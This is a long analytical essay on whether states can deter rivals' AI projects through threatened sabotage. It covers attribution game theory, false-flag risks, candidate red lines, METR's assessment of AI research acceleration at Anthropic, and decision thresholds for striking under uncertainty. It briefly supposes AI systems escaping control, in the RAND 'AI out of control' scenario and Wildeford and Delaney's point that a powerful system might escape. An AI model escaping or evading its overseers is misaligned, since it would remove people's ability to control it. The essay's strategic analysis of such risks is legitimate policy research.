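One of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises suggests how officials might react to an attack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which participants had to advise the president during a massive cyberattack. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI out of control. They treated finding the sender as urgent, but they also wanted a plan for tracking down and shutting off compromised systems whoever was responsible.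 The fictional attack did far more damage than a failed training run would, so officials might be calmer about sabotage.

### A model with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to study how uncertain attribution affects deterrence by punishment. The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then receives a signal representing everything it can learn about the event, such as the target, the malicious code and the location of the servers. The signal is noisy, so the same evidence can follow an attack by one state, an attack by another, or no attack. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

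An attacker gains something from a strike but loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* from retaliating but loses 1 if it hits an innocent state. It therefore retaliates when its confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it must be more than 75% sure.

The attacker compares its gain with the *extra* risk of retaliation that a strike would bring. If a state faces a 20% chance of retaliation when it does nothing and a 50% chance when it attacks, only the difference of 30 percentage points deters it. False alarms and mistaken blame therefore weaken deterrence even when the defender retaliates often.

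The main finding is that one aggressive suspect emboldens the others. If two states attack equally often and leave identical evidence, the defender thinks each is 50% likely to be guilty. If one starts to attack four times as often as the other, the defender thinks it is 80% likely to be guilty and the other 20%. The quieter state is then less likely to suffer retaliation for its attacks, so it attacks more. Attacks do not increase without limit, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks relative to the other. If both doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before.

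A state therefore cannot deter its rivals one at a time. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same three scholars, argues that an American focus on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive. If Washington blamed China for every suspicious failure at an American AI company, every other state with capable hackers would find it easier to hide its own attacks.

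The model also shows why investigators cannot interpret forensic evidence on its own. Suppose someone sabotages an AI project in a third state, C, and only A or B could have done it. Before seeing any evidence, C's analysts think A is three times as likely as B to be guilty, perhaps because A has committed sabotage before. Forensic tests, which identify the right culprit 80% of the time, then point to B.

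In 1,000 such cases, A would be guilty in 750 and B in 250. The tests would point to B correctly in 200 of B's cases and wrongly in 150 of A's. So when the tests point to B, the chance that B is guilty is 200 out of 350, or 57%, which is much less than 80%.

Now suppose A sometimes plants false clues, so that the evidence points to B in half of the cases where A is guilty, or 375 cases. When the evidence points to B, the chance that B is guilty then falls to about 35% (200 out of 575). C's tests still detect B as well as before, but A's forgeries make a result that points to B much less informative. They also help B when it *is* guilty, because it can plausibly say that A framed it.

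### When better attribution backfires

One would expect better attribution to improve deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that this depends on which errors it removes:

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks | A possible example for an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| It detects more attacks whose culprit is clear | Fewer, or no change | Finding intrusions that only B could have carried out |
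| It raises fewer false alarms | Fewer, or no change | Diagnosing faulty chips before anyone suspects sabotage |
| It detects more attacks and identifies culprits as well as before | Fewer, or no change | Checking training runs more often with the same forensic skill |
| It misses attacks that it could not have pinned on the culprit anyway | Fewer, or no change | Overlooking minor intrusions that would confuse the case against B |
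| It detects more attacks of unclear origin | Can be more | Noticing more corrupted data without knowing who planted it |
| It seeks near-certainty where it already had enough evidence to retaliate | Can be more | Learning to find B's signature in only a few of B's attacks |

The two results in the bottom rows are surprising, and the paper illustrates each with invented numbers. In one example, Iran suspects Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest all look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%, so when an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76% sure that it is. If an attack looks Saudi, Iran can be certain that it is.

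Iran then improves its monitoring and detects every Israeli attack, but the third that it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is no longer reliable, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence in evidence against Israel falls to 67%, and Iran stops acting on that evidence too. Iran now detects more attacks than it did before the improvement but doesn't retaliate against any of them.

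The other example has a single suspect, North Korea. A pattern of evidence follows 75% of its attacks but also appears 25% of the time when there has been no attack. The United States will retaliate if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea ends up attacking at a quarter of its opportunities, because if it attacked more often, the pattern would be convincing enough for the United States to retaliate every time it appeared.

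American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in 25% of the attacks. When they see the usual pattern without the code, they are less sure that North Korea attacked, since a real attack might have contained it. The United States retaliates less often in those cases, and North Korea increases its attacks, striking at a third of its opportunities. A's investigators could have the same problem if they occasionally obtained an attacker's own records, because every case without such records would look weak.

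These results assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's attribution is. An improvement they don't know about can only help the defender. Better evidence also makes retaliation more accurate, which may be worth having even if attacks increase.

The model suggests that a defender should commit to a policy in advance. In another example, a defender that can commit retaliates after the stronger evidence 75% of the time instead of 50%, and no longer retaliates after the weaker evidence. Attacks become rarer, so a larger share of the weak signals are false alarms. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three scholars, likewise advises policymakers to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it is not.

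Baliga and colleagues also find that giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it because the defender is tempted to use it when unsure who attacked. This result is hard to apply to nuclear-armed rivals because the model ends when the defender retaliates. In reality B could hit back, and that risk is a good reason for A to want milder options.

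### When a victim gains by staying silent

Governments do not always blame the culprit, even when they know who it is. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. Blame can hurt some attackers, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because exposure would embarrass them. Others have nothing to fear from blame, and accusing them only makes the victim look weak.

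A victim that is unsure which kind of attacker it faces should assign blame if the probability that blame would hurt the attacker exceeds

(*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*)

where *C* is the cost of accusing an attacker it cannot hurt, *n* is the cost of saying nothing, and *g* is the gain from blaming one it can hurt. If *C* is 6, *n* is 1 and *g* is 4, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raises the cost of silence from 1 to 4, the threshold drops to 20%. An outcry can therefore push a government into an accusation without giving it any new evidence.

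When Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues argue that Syria probably knew who was responsible but could not respond effectively, so an accusation would have harmed it more than silence. They give the same explanation for Japan's restraint when China cut off rare earth exports to make Japan release a detained fishing captain. The explanations are plausible, but Edwards and colleagues fitted them to events whose outcomes they already knew, and nobody can measure how much silence harmed Syria.

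In this model, better attribution rarely deters an attacker by itself. An attacker with nothing to fear from being blamed will attack however good the victim's investigators are. Deterrence improves if the attacker gains less from the attack or loses more when the victim blames it. A would therefore need to be able to punish B, as well as prove that B attacked.

Edwards and colleagues do see one danger in unequal attribution. A state that cannot tell who is attacking it, and doubts that blaming the attacker would help, is likely to become a victim. It may decide to attack first because it has little to lose. They conclude that peace would be more stable if both sides could attribute attacks well, which gives A a reason to want B to be good at attribution too.

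### A third state that lets a rival take the blame

The risk of mistaken blame is greatest when another state is trying to cause it. C might sabotage A's training run and leave clues that point to B. If A retaliated by sabotaging B's project, C would have slowed both leaders with one attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might hope to disrupt its rivals' work or steal their models. Although their reasoning implies that C's sabotage would still contribute to deterrence, by making racing less attractive to A, it could also start a war between A and B.

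Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, an impostor will most often imitate states that are aggressive, that are easy to imitate, or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Impostors imitate the last group because the defender is more inclined to believe evidence that points to a state whose attacks are usually easy to recognise. So if state A becomes better at recognising state B's hackers, state C has more reason to pose as B.

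Edwards and colleagues describe how a third party can break a peace between two states, A and B. This happens only if A is confident enough to blame B and B then finds it worthwhile to strike back. The provocation can be unintentional. In 1998 the U.S. Defense Department found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

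One proposed remedy is to hold a government responsible for every attack from its territory. Edwards and colleagues give an example where this made sense. In 2008 Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas responsible for rockets another group fired from there. The threat was credible because Hamas could restrain the group and had something to lose. Baliga and colleagues object to applying such a rule to cyberattacks, because a server's location is weak evidence of who attacked and an impostor can choose it. The rule would be especially dangerous between A and B, since C could start a fight between them just by renting or hijacking computers in B.

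Mistakes in attribution might occasionally prevent escalation. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a state may not hit back if it suffers retaliation for something it did not do and cannot tell who retaliated. They have not modelled this, and it is not very reassuring if B already regards A as its main enemy and would suspect A at once.

B could tell A that it is innocent, but a guilty B would say the same. To persuade A, B would have to offer something a guilty state would be reluctant to give, such as access to the computers the attack appeared to come from.

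## Red lines and the conditions for deterrence

State A cannot deter State B from building something dangerous unless B knows what A will not tolerate, even if A can trace every hostile act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this as one of seven conditions for successful deterrence.

Abecassis illustrates these conditions with Taiwan. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, and its implicit red line is the start of one. China cannot take the island by force without crossing that line, and everyone would notice an invasion. The hard questions are whether the United States would fight and whether China would think taking the island was worth the consequences. With AI, A faces difficulties well before those questions arise.

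The table matches each condition to the closest of the seven features that Wildeford and Delaney think make nuclear deterrence reliable. The last column is filled in as if A could see everything inside B's programme, to separate the problems that better intelligence could solve from those it could not.

| Condition | Nearest nuclear feature | If A could see everything |
|---|---|---|
| B cannot do what A fears without crossing the red line | A clear line, the launch of missiles | Still fails |
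| A can monitor the line | Incoming missiles are visible | Met |
| A can communicate the line clearly | Both sides understand the stand-off | Partly met |
| A has the means to carry out its threat | Enough weapons survive a first strike and get through | Easier, but still doubtful |
| A has the will to carry it out | None | Easier, but still doubtful |
| The threat outweighs B's likely gain | Retaliation would be devastating | Fails if B expects to gain enough |
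| B responds to costs and benefits | None | Uncertain |

Wildeford and Delaney judge that AI lacks a clear line, visibility, shared understanding and reliable attribution. They are unsure whether a state could still retaliate after an AI attack, or whether its sabotage would succeed. Their remaining feature, which is not on Abecassis's list, is that people seldom lose control of nuclear weapons. A missile can sit unused for decades, but a powerful AI system might escape, so A may fear B's system even if B never uses it.

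In this respect, AI resembles the spread of nuclear weapons more than their use. The red line is launching a weapon for the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and building one for other states. Wildeford and Delaney call the line against building "quite clear and visible" too. The mistakes over Iraq suggest that it is less visible than they think, but inspectors at least know what a bomb programme needs.

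### Where better intelligence would help

Monitoring depends most directly on intelligence. MAIM's defenders hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would show who was crossing the line. MIRI's essay points out that this is circular, because A needs inspections to know when its threat applies and a believable threat to get those inspections. A could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as B's ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, until B let inspectors in. Abecassis thinks such blackmail would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it.

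Communicating a red line depends partly on defining it clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" would not work. The usual Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the threat might seem to forbid much of China's software industry. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a more specific line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. B could understand that line, though A might still have to define "fully".

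Knowing the layout of B's programme would also make sabotage easier. But developers can usually restore a saved copy of a model from before the damage, and owners can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected, and that AI hardware is more varied and spread among more owners. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Exercises are weak evidence because their designers decide how well sabotage works, and Abecassis calls the sample limited.

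A's leaders might be more willing to act if they were certain of B's plans, but they would still be risking a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. B might therefore understand A's threat perfectly and still dismiss it as a bluff.

### Where better intelligence would not help

Two of the conditions could fail even if A had a spy in each of B's laboratories. The first condition is that B cannot do what A fears without crossing the line. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model that B trains to write better commercial software will probably also be better at AI research. Even B's own engineers could not say which part of the project was dangerous. To meet this condition, A would have to draw its line broadly enough to cover ordinary progress, which MAIM is supposed to allow.

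The other condition is that the threat outweighs B's likely gain. In the earlier example, B's project cost 30 and was worth 100 if it succeeded, so B would give up if it expected the project to fail more than 70% of the time. If B believes that success would bring lasting dominance, worth 1,000, A must make failure more than 97% likely, which few saboteurs could promise. A could also threaten wider punishment. If B expected an attempt to cost it a further 270 in lost trade or damaged infrastructure, the required chance of failure would drop back to 70%. MIRI's essay likewise concludes, without numbers, that sabotage that only delays B is too weak, so MAIM would probably have to rely on broader attacks, which are more likely to escalate.

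The calculation assumes that B decides by the average outcome. A cautious government might refuse a gamble with a good average if losing meant wasting a fortune or starting a war, and Abecassis accepts that this helps MAIM. But leaders who fear that a rival will dominate them may take risks they would normally refuse. The decision-makers may also be company executives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its competitors unless it "closes the loop" by having AI improve AI. A Chinese threat to Washington would not change that commercial pressure unless Washington was willing to restrain the company.

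### Five possible red lines

A useful red line is visible, leaves time to respond, and covers little harmless activity. None of the main candidates meets all three conditions.

| Red line | Could A see B cross it? | Would A have time to respond? | Harmless activity it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity of computing power | Often at large sites, seldom at small or scattered ones | Usually months or more | A great deal, since most large sites have ordinary customers |
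| Advanced chip production | Yes, because few companies can do it | Years if B has few chips, much less if it has millions | Nearly all of it, including chips for phones and laptops |
| A measured dangerous capability | Only if A can test the model | Little, because the model already exists | Some, such as finding software flaws in order to fix them |
| Automated AI research | Probably not from outside | Months or years on most forecasts, possibly much less | Little if the line is full automation, a great deal if it is partial |
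| Hardening a site against attack | Bunkers yes, better computer security mostly no | Perhaps, if construction has only begun | A great deal, since every owner fears thieves |

A limit on computing power would soon be out of date. Suppose A declares that none of B's projects may use more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, B could reach the same capability two years later with about 12,500. Over the same two years, the largest commercial sites would grow about elevenfold at their recent pace. A would have to keep lowering its limit while more commercial sites rose above it. A site with 12,500 H100-equivalents would use about 16 MW, not far above the size at which satellites become unreliable for detecting sites.

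Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A could monitor either more easily than research, and would not need to judge how capable each model was. Abecassis acknowledges that such a line would hold back advanced AI altogether, including its benefits. It would also come late for the United States and China, which already have millions of chips. Most of America's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so if China used force to uphold the line, it might cross the American red line on Taiwan.

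A line based on capability is closer to what A fears. According to MIRI, *Superintelligence Strategy* names three "critical capabilities" in its appendix: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a CNAS study of Chinese AI, argues that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, because relative rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Judging models by capability makes sense for one that can run a hacking campaign, which would be dangerous even if the United States had a better one, but it makes less sense for the fear of dominance, which depends on the gap between the two countries.

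Either way, A must be able to test the model. Remler notes that by June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. Its staff could obtain those models. Testing may also be getting less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

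Hardening is the most awkward candidate for a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would be alarming if the state also refused to talk and ignored milder sabotage. But *Superintelligence Strategy* urges states to protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors, and many of the same precautions would keep out a rival's spies. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might harden its AI projects and hide their progress as an alternative to accepting MAIM. B could do this because it was racing for dominance or simply because A had threatened to sabotage it.

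### How research becomes automated

Automated AI research is MAIM's preferred red line, but people already do research with AI's help, and this turns into full automation gradually.

Suppose AI does part of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The work goes twice as fast when AI does half of it, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Real research would speed up less, because experiments take time and chips. This gradual speedup gives A no obvious point at which to object, and most of it could come before research is fully automated. B could keep a few engineers to approve designs and truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. If A instead forbade research that was "mostly" automated, it might be condemning what its own companies normally do.

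A rival can take what it wants in steps too small to justify a war, which strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis raises this problem as an objection to MAIM, as do Wildeford and Delaney. The evaluation group METR (2026) made a related point in May when it criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

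### Weeks or years

How much the gradual approach matters depends on how quickly superintelligence follows full automation. If it took several years, A could notice full automation late and still have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. They attribute a forecast of days to weeks to Abecassis, but the MIRI essay gives no figure and says only that others find it plausible that the process could move too fast for any response. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

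Much of the disagreement is about how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a very simple model in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally. In this model, if the supply of chips stays the same, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

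On the same assumption, doing a decade's research in a year would take 100 times as much labour, and doing it in a month would take 14,400 times as much. A forecast of weeks therefore requires an enormous AI workforce, or research that needs few experiments. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises these figures further. But each better model adds to the labour available for developing the next, so progress could accelerate itself. Cotra thinks that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This is more a warning about a trend than a forecast, but a year is uncomfortably close to the nine months that A needed to agree on a response in the earlier example.

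### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 outsiders had an unusually good chance to see how close one company was to this line. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the following week. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI and its risks had come from the companies themselves.

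Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's evaluation, which drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, again with substantial uncertainty.

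The test scores show why the range is so wide. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's own index of benchmark results found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

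Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms, possible bottlenecks and forecasts, which a reader would need to decide between weeks and years. Ambiguity was another obstacle, as METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR's team was not unanimous.

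Anthropic's safety policy sets a red line of its own, a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

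On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document published a day earlier said that the company's newest model had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the document was about a single model and the declaration was about where the company's research was heading. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought the company had already met the threshold.

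A company can sensibly apply its safety policy when it only expects to cross a threshold, because precautions take time to prepare and a false alarm does relatively little harm. A state that carried out sabotage on the same basis would be attacking because of a forecast, and it would teach companies to stop announcing that they had crossed such thresholds. If A had tied its threat to a doubling of B's research speed, even evidence as good as METR's would have left A unsure whether B had crossed the line.

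### What a foreign service could know

A Chinese intelligence officer could learn a lot about Anthropic for free. The company's prospectus describes its plans, and METR's main conclusions are public. But these sources reveal more about intentions than about progress, and the officer would have to accept the most important judgements without being able to check them.

Watching only the models that companies release would be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Wildeford's observation that the acceleration is visible only if one includes the unreleased models that companies use internally. From public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Specialists also underestimated the trend. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3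 times in 2026.

Spies could fill some of the gaps. Brinsa considers the date when most employees gained access to a new model one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment, and a single insider could disclose it. Other secrets could mislead the state that obtains them. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A foreign service that intercepted the polls might tell its leaders that Anthropic was developing AI 12 times faster, when METR's estimate was two times.

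Even an intelligence service that stole everything METR saw would be left with METR's uncertainty, and it would find it harder to ask the staff what the numbers meant. It also might not learn what the chips were for. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this check midway. Since even invited evaluators could not settle that question, A should not expect its spies to find out how B divides its computing power.

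### When ambiguity deters

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required highly precise red lines. A state can use exact thresholds, deliberate vagueness or continuing conversation to influence how its rival sees the risks, and MAIM would use all three.

American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws similarly often use elastic words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave, while tax law, which is unusually precise, is fragile.

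A precise limit shows a rival how far it can safely go. In 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips that exceeded stated limits on computing speed and data exchange. Nvidia then sold versions with slower data exchange to stay within the rules, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Washington had to tighten the limits a year later. If the rule had been vaguer, Nvidia might have left a larger margin.

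The power grid is a less convincing example. A rival has little to gain from blacking out American cities in peacetime, so the grid might have been safe without any nuclear threat. Even if the threat did deter an attack, it did not deter preparations for one. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organisations, apparently to prepare for disrupting them in a crisis. China denied the accusation.

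The legal comparison also leaves out the courts. A driver who is unsure what "reasonable care" means can look at thousands of earlier judgments, and a court will settle any dispute, but A and B have no court to settle theirs. Hendrycks and Khoja propose regular talks instead, in which each state explains how it would respond to particular developments. These talks could gradually make a vague line clearer if both states were willing to discuss what was happening in their laboratories.

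A vague red line failed more visibly in Syria. In August 2012 President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government that it would cross a red line if "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons began moving around or being used, without making clear how many that was. By the following June, American officials had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale. The United States responded by promising the rebels more support. In August 2013 a much larger attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared to strike, then accepted a Russian plan to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons instead. The Syrian government may have had other reasons for the larger attack, but it had learned from the earlier ones that small violations drew only a weak response.

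Ambiguity seems to deter best when the forbidden act is unmistakable and a rival gains little by doing only part of it. American policy on Taiwan meets both conditions. It leaves the American response uncertain, but the forbidden act, an invasion, is clear, and a partial invasion would gain China little. AI research meets neither condition, because each small advance is profitable, hard for outsiders to see, and too minor to justify an attack. A vague line would encourage B to keep advancing until A objected, and B's companies would have commercial reasons to do so even if B's leaders were cautious.

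A would therefore probably do better to be clear about what B must not do and vague about how A would respond. But A can enforce a clear rule only if it can see B break it, so the rule would have to be about chips and large data centres, where most of what it would forbid is harmless.

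## Deciding to act under uncertainty

A's leaders will probably have to decide what to do before they are sure that B has crossed any line. Suppose their analysts see a 30% chance that B's building houses a covert project, as in the earlier example with a single alarm. Whether A should sabotage the site depends on how much harm the project could do, how likely sabotage is to stop it, and what downsides sabotage would have for A.

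### A threshold for action

Call the probability of a real threat *p*, the harm it would do if nobody stopped it *D*, the chance that A's action would stop it *e*, and the cost of acting *c*. A pays *c* whether or not the threat is real. It avoids *D* only if the threat is real and the action works, which has a probability of *p* × *e*. Acting therefore pays on average if *p* × *e* × *D* is greater than *c*, or in other words if

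*p* > *c* ÷ (*e* × *D*)

If *c* is 10, *e* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, the threshold is 20%, so a 30% chance is enough for A to act. If *D* is only 50, the threshold is 40%, and A should leave the building alone. Two ministers who accept the same intelligence report could therefore disagree about what to do because they estimate *D* differently.

*D* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Stokes argues in a report for CNAS that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, which suggests a moderate figure. Someone who expects a rival's superintelligence to end A's existence as an independent state would choose an enormous one. If *D* is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. If *D* is unlimited, the threshold is zero, and A should attack any building it has the slightest suspicion about. B could use the same reasoning to justify attacking A's buildings.

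This reasoning is flawed because it leaves out the war that acting might start. Suppose that sabotage has a 5% chance of starting a war as harmful as the threat. A must then add 0.05 × *D* to the expected harm of acting. With *D* at 100, the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. However large *D* becomes, the threshold never falls below 10%, because the harm from a possible war grows along with the harm from the threat. Leaders who say that national survival justifies acting on a 1% suspicion usually forget that acting may also endanger survival.

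### Delay, reaction and waiting

The simple rule also assumes that a successful action removes the threat for good, but sabotage often only delays it. If a year's delay gave A a 40% chance of making itself safe, a successful attack would be worth 40 rather than 100, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%.

B might also respond by working harder on its programme and hiding it better. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it delayed one route to a weapon but encouraged Iraq to put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme, which was harder to detect. Some historians who have studied Iraqi sources think the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to building a bomb.

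A's leaders can also wait for better evidence. If there were 100 sites like B's, each with a 30% chance of housing a covert project, A could attack all of them. It would lose 1,000 from the attacks but avoid losing 1,500 by stopping 15 of the 30 real threats, for a net gain of 500. If A first waited a month, the second indicator from the earlier example would appear at 24 of the real projects and 7 of the innocent sites. By attacking only those 31, A would lose 310 but avoid losing 1,200 by stopping 12 threats, for a net gain of 890.

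Waiting is better here because it spares 63 innocent sites and reduces A's successes by only three. But if B were strengthening its defences during that month, A's chance of success might fall. If it fell below about 34%, A would have done better to act at once.

Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. With *D* at 1,000 and no allowance for war, the simple rule gives a threshold of 2%. If the second indicator did not appear, the chance of a covert project would still be about 9%, so A would attack anyway. If a leader's estimate of the stakes is so high that no plausible report could prevent an attack, the leader should probably re-examine the estimate.

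### China's bomb in 1964

The American government faced a decision of this kind about China in 1963. President John F. Kennedy was alarmed by China's nuclear programme and had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against it. Khrushchev was not interested.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. A few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power, so *D* was smaller than many people feared. The United States might not know where all the important plants were, and China could rebuild, so *e* was doubtful. An unprovoked attack would also do the United States serious political and military harm. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack at that time.

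China tested a nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In August, American analysts had judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, so the government had less time than it thought. The consequences were not as bad as Kennedy had feared, and by 1972 President Richard Nixon was in Beijing to seek China's help against the Soviet Union. A good outcome does not prove that the decision was right, but it is a reminder that a rival's intentions can change in either direction. American planners also had an advantage that A's leaders lack, because they knew roughly what a bomb could do.

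### Why rivals might fight over the future

War is expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon gave reasons why they sometimes fail. One is that each side may know things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise after it has become stronger.

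To see how this could lead to war, suppose A and B share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would get all the benefits for that period. A would have a 60% chance of winning today. If each side lost 50 from fighting, A could expect 550 from a war (0.6 × 1,000 − 50) and B could expect 350. Both would do better to split the benefits 60 to 40 in peace, which would give A 600 and B 400.

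But suppose B will have a powerful AI system in a year, and A's chance of winning will then drop to 20%. Fighting then would get A only an expected 130 over the remaining nine years (0.2 × 900 − 50), so B would have to leave A only slightly more than that to keep the peace. B could promise to go on giving A 60 a year, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Even if B gave A everything in the first year, A would end up with about 230, far less than the 550 it could expect from attacking now. A may therefore start a war that both sides would rather avoid. Fearon noted that such a state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

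Robert Powell's 2006 article "War as a Commitment Problem" argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie many seemingly different explanations of war. Speed matters because it limits what the rising state can offer in compensation. If A's chance of winning fell by four percentage points a year, it would reach 24% by the tenth year, nearly as low as in the sudden case. But B could compensate A each year for that year's loss of strength, so A would never have a reason to fight.

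Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that advanced AI might help states to make binding commitments. If so, it could solve the problem it had created, though perhaps too late to reassure a rival that was deciding whether to attack before the AI existed. They also argue that AI could make Fearon's other problem worse, because governments can count aircraft and missiles but not AI capabilities, and so may disagree about who is stronger. If one side's hackers had secretly compromised the other's weapons, both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

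### When the programme may be secret

In the example, everyone knows that B's AI system is coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2014 article "Known Unknowns" considers what happens when A cannot be sure of this. It starts from the fact that a state usually has to choose to build the weapons that make it stronger. If A can see B making that choice, A's threat to attack will deter B, and neither side needs to fight. If B can hide its work, B may hope to reveal a finished weapon before anyone can stop it. A knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

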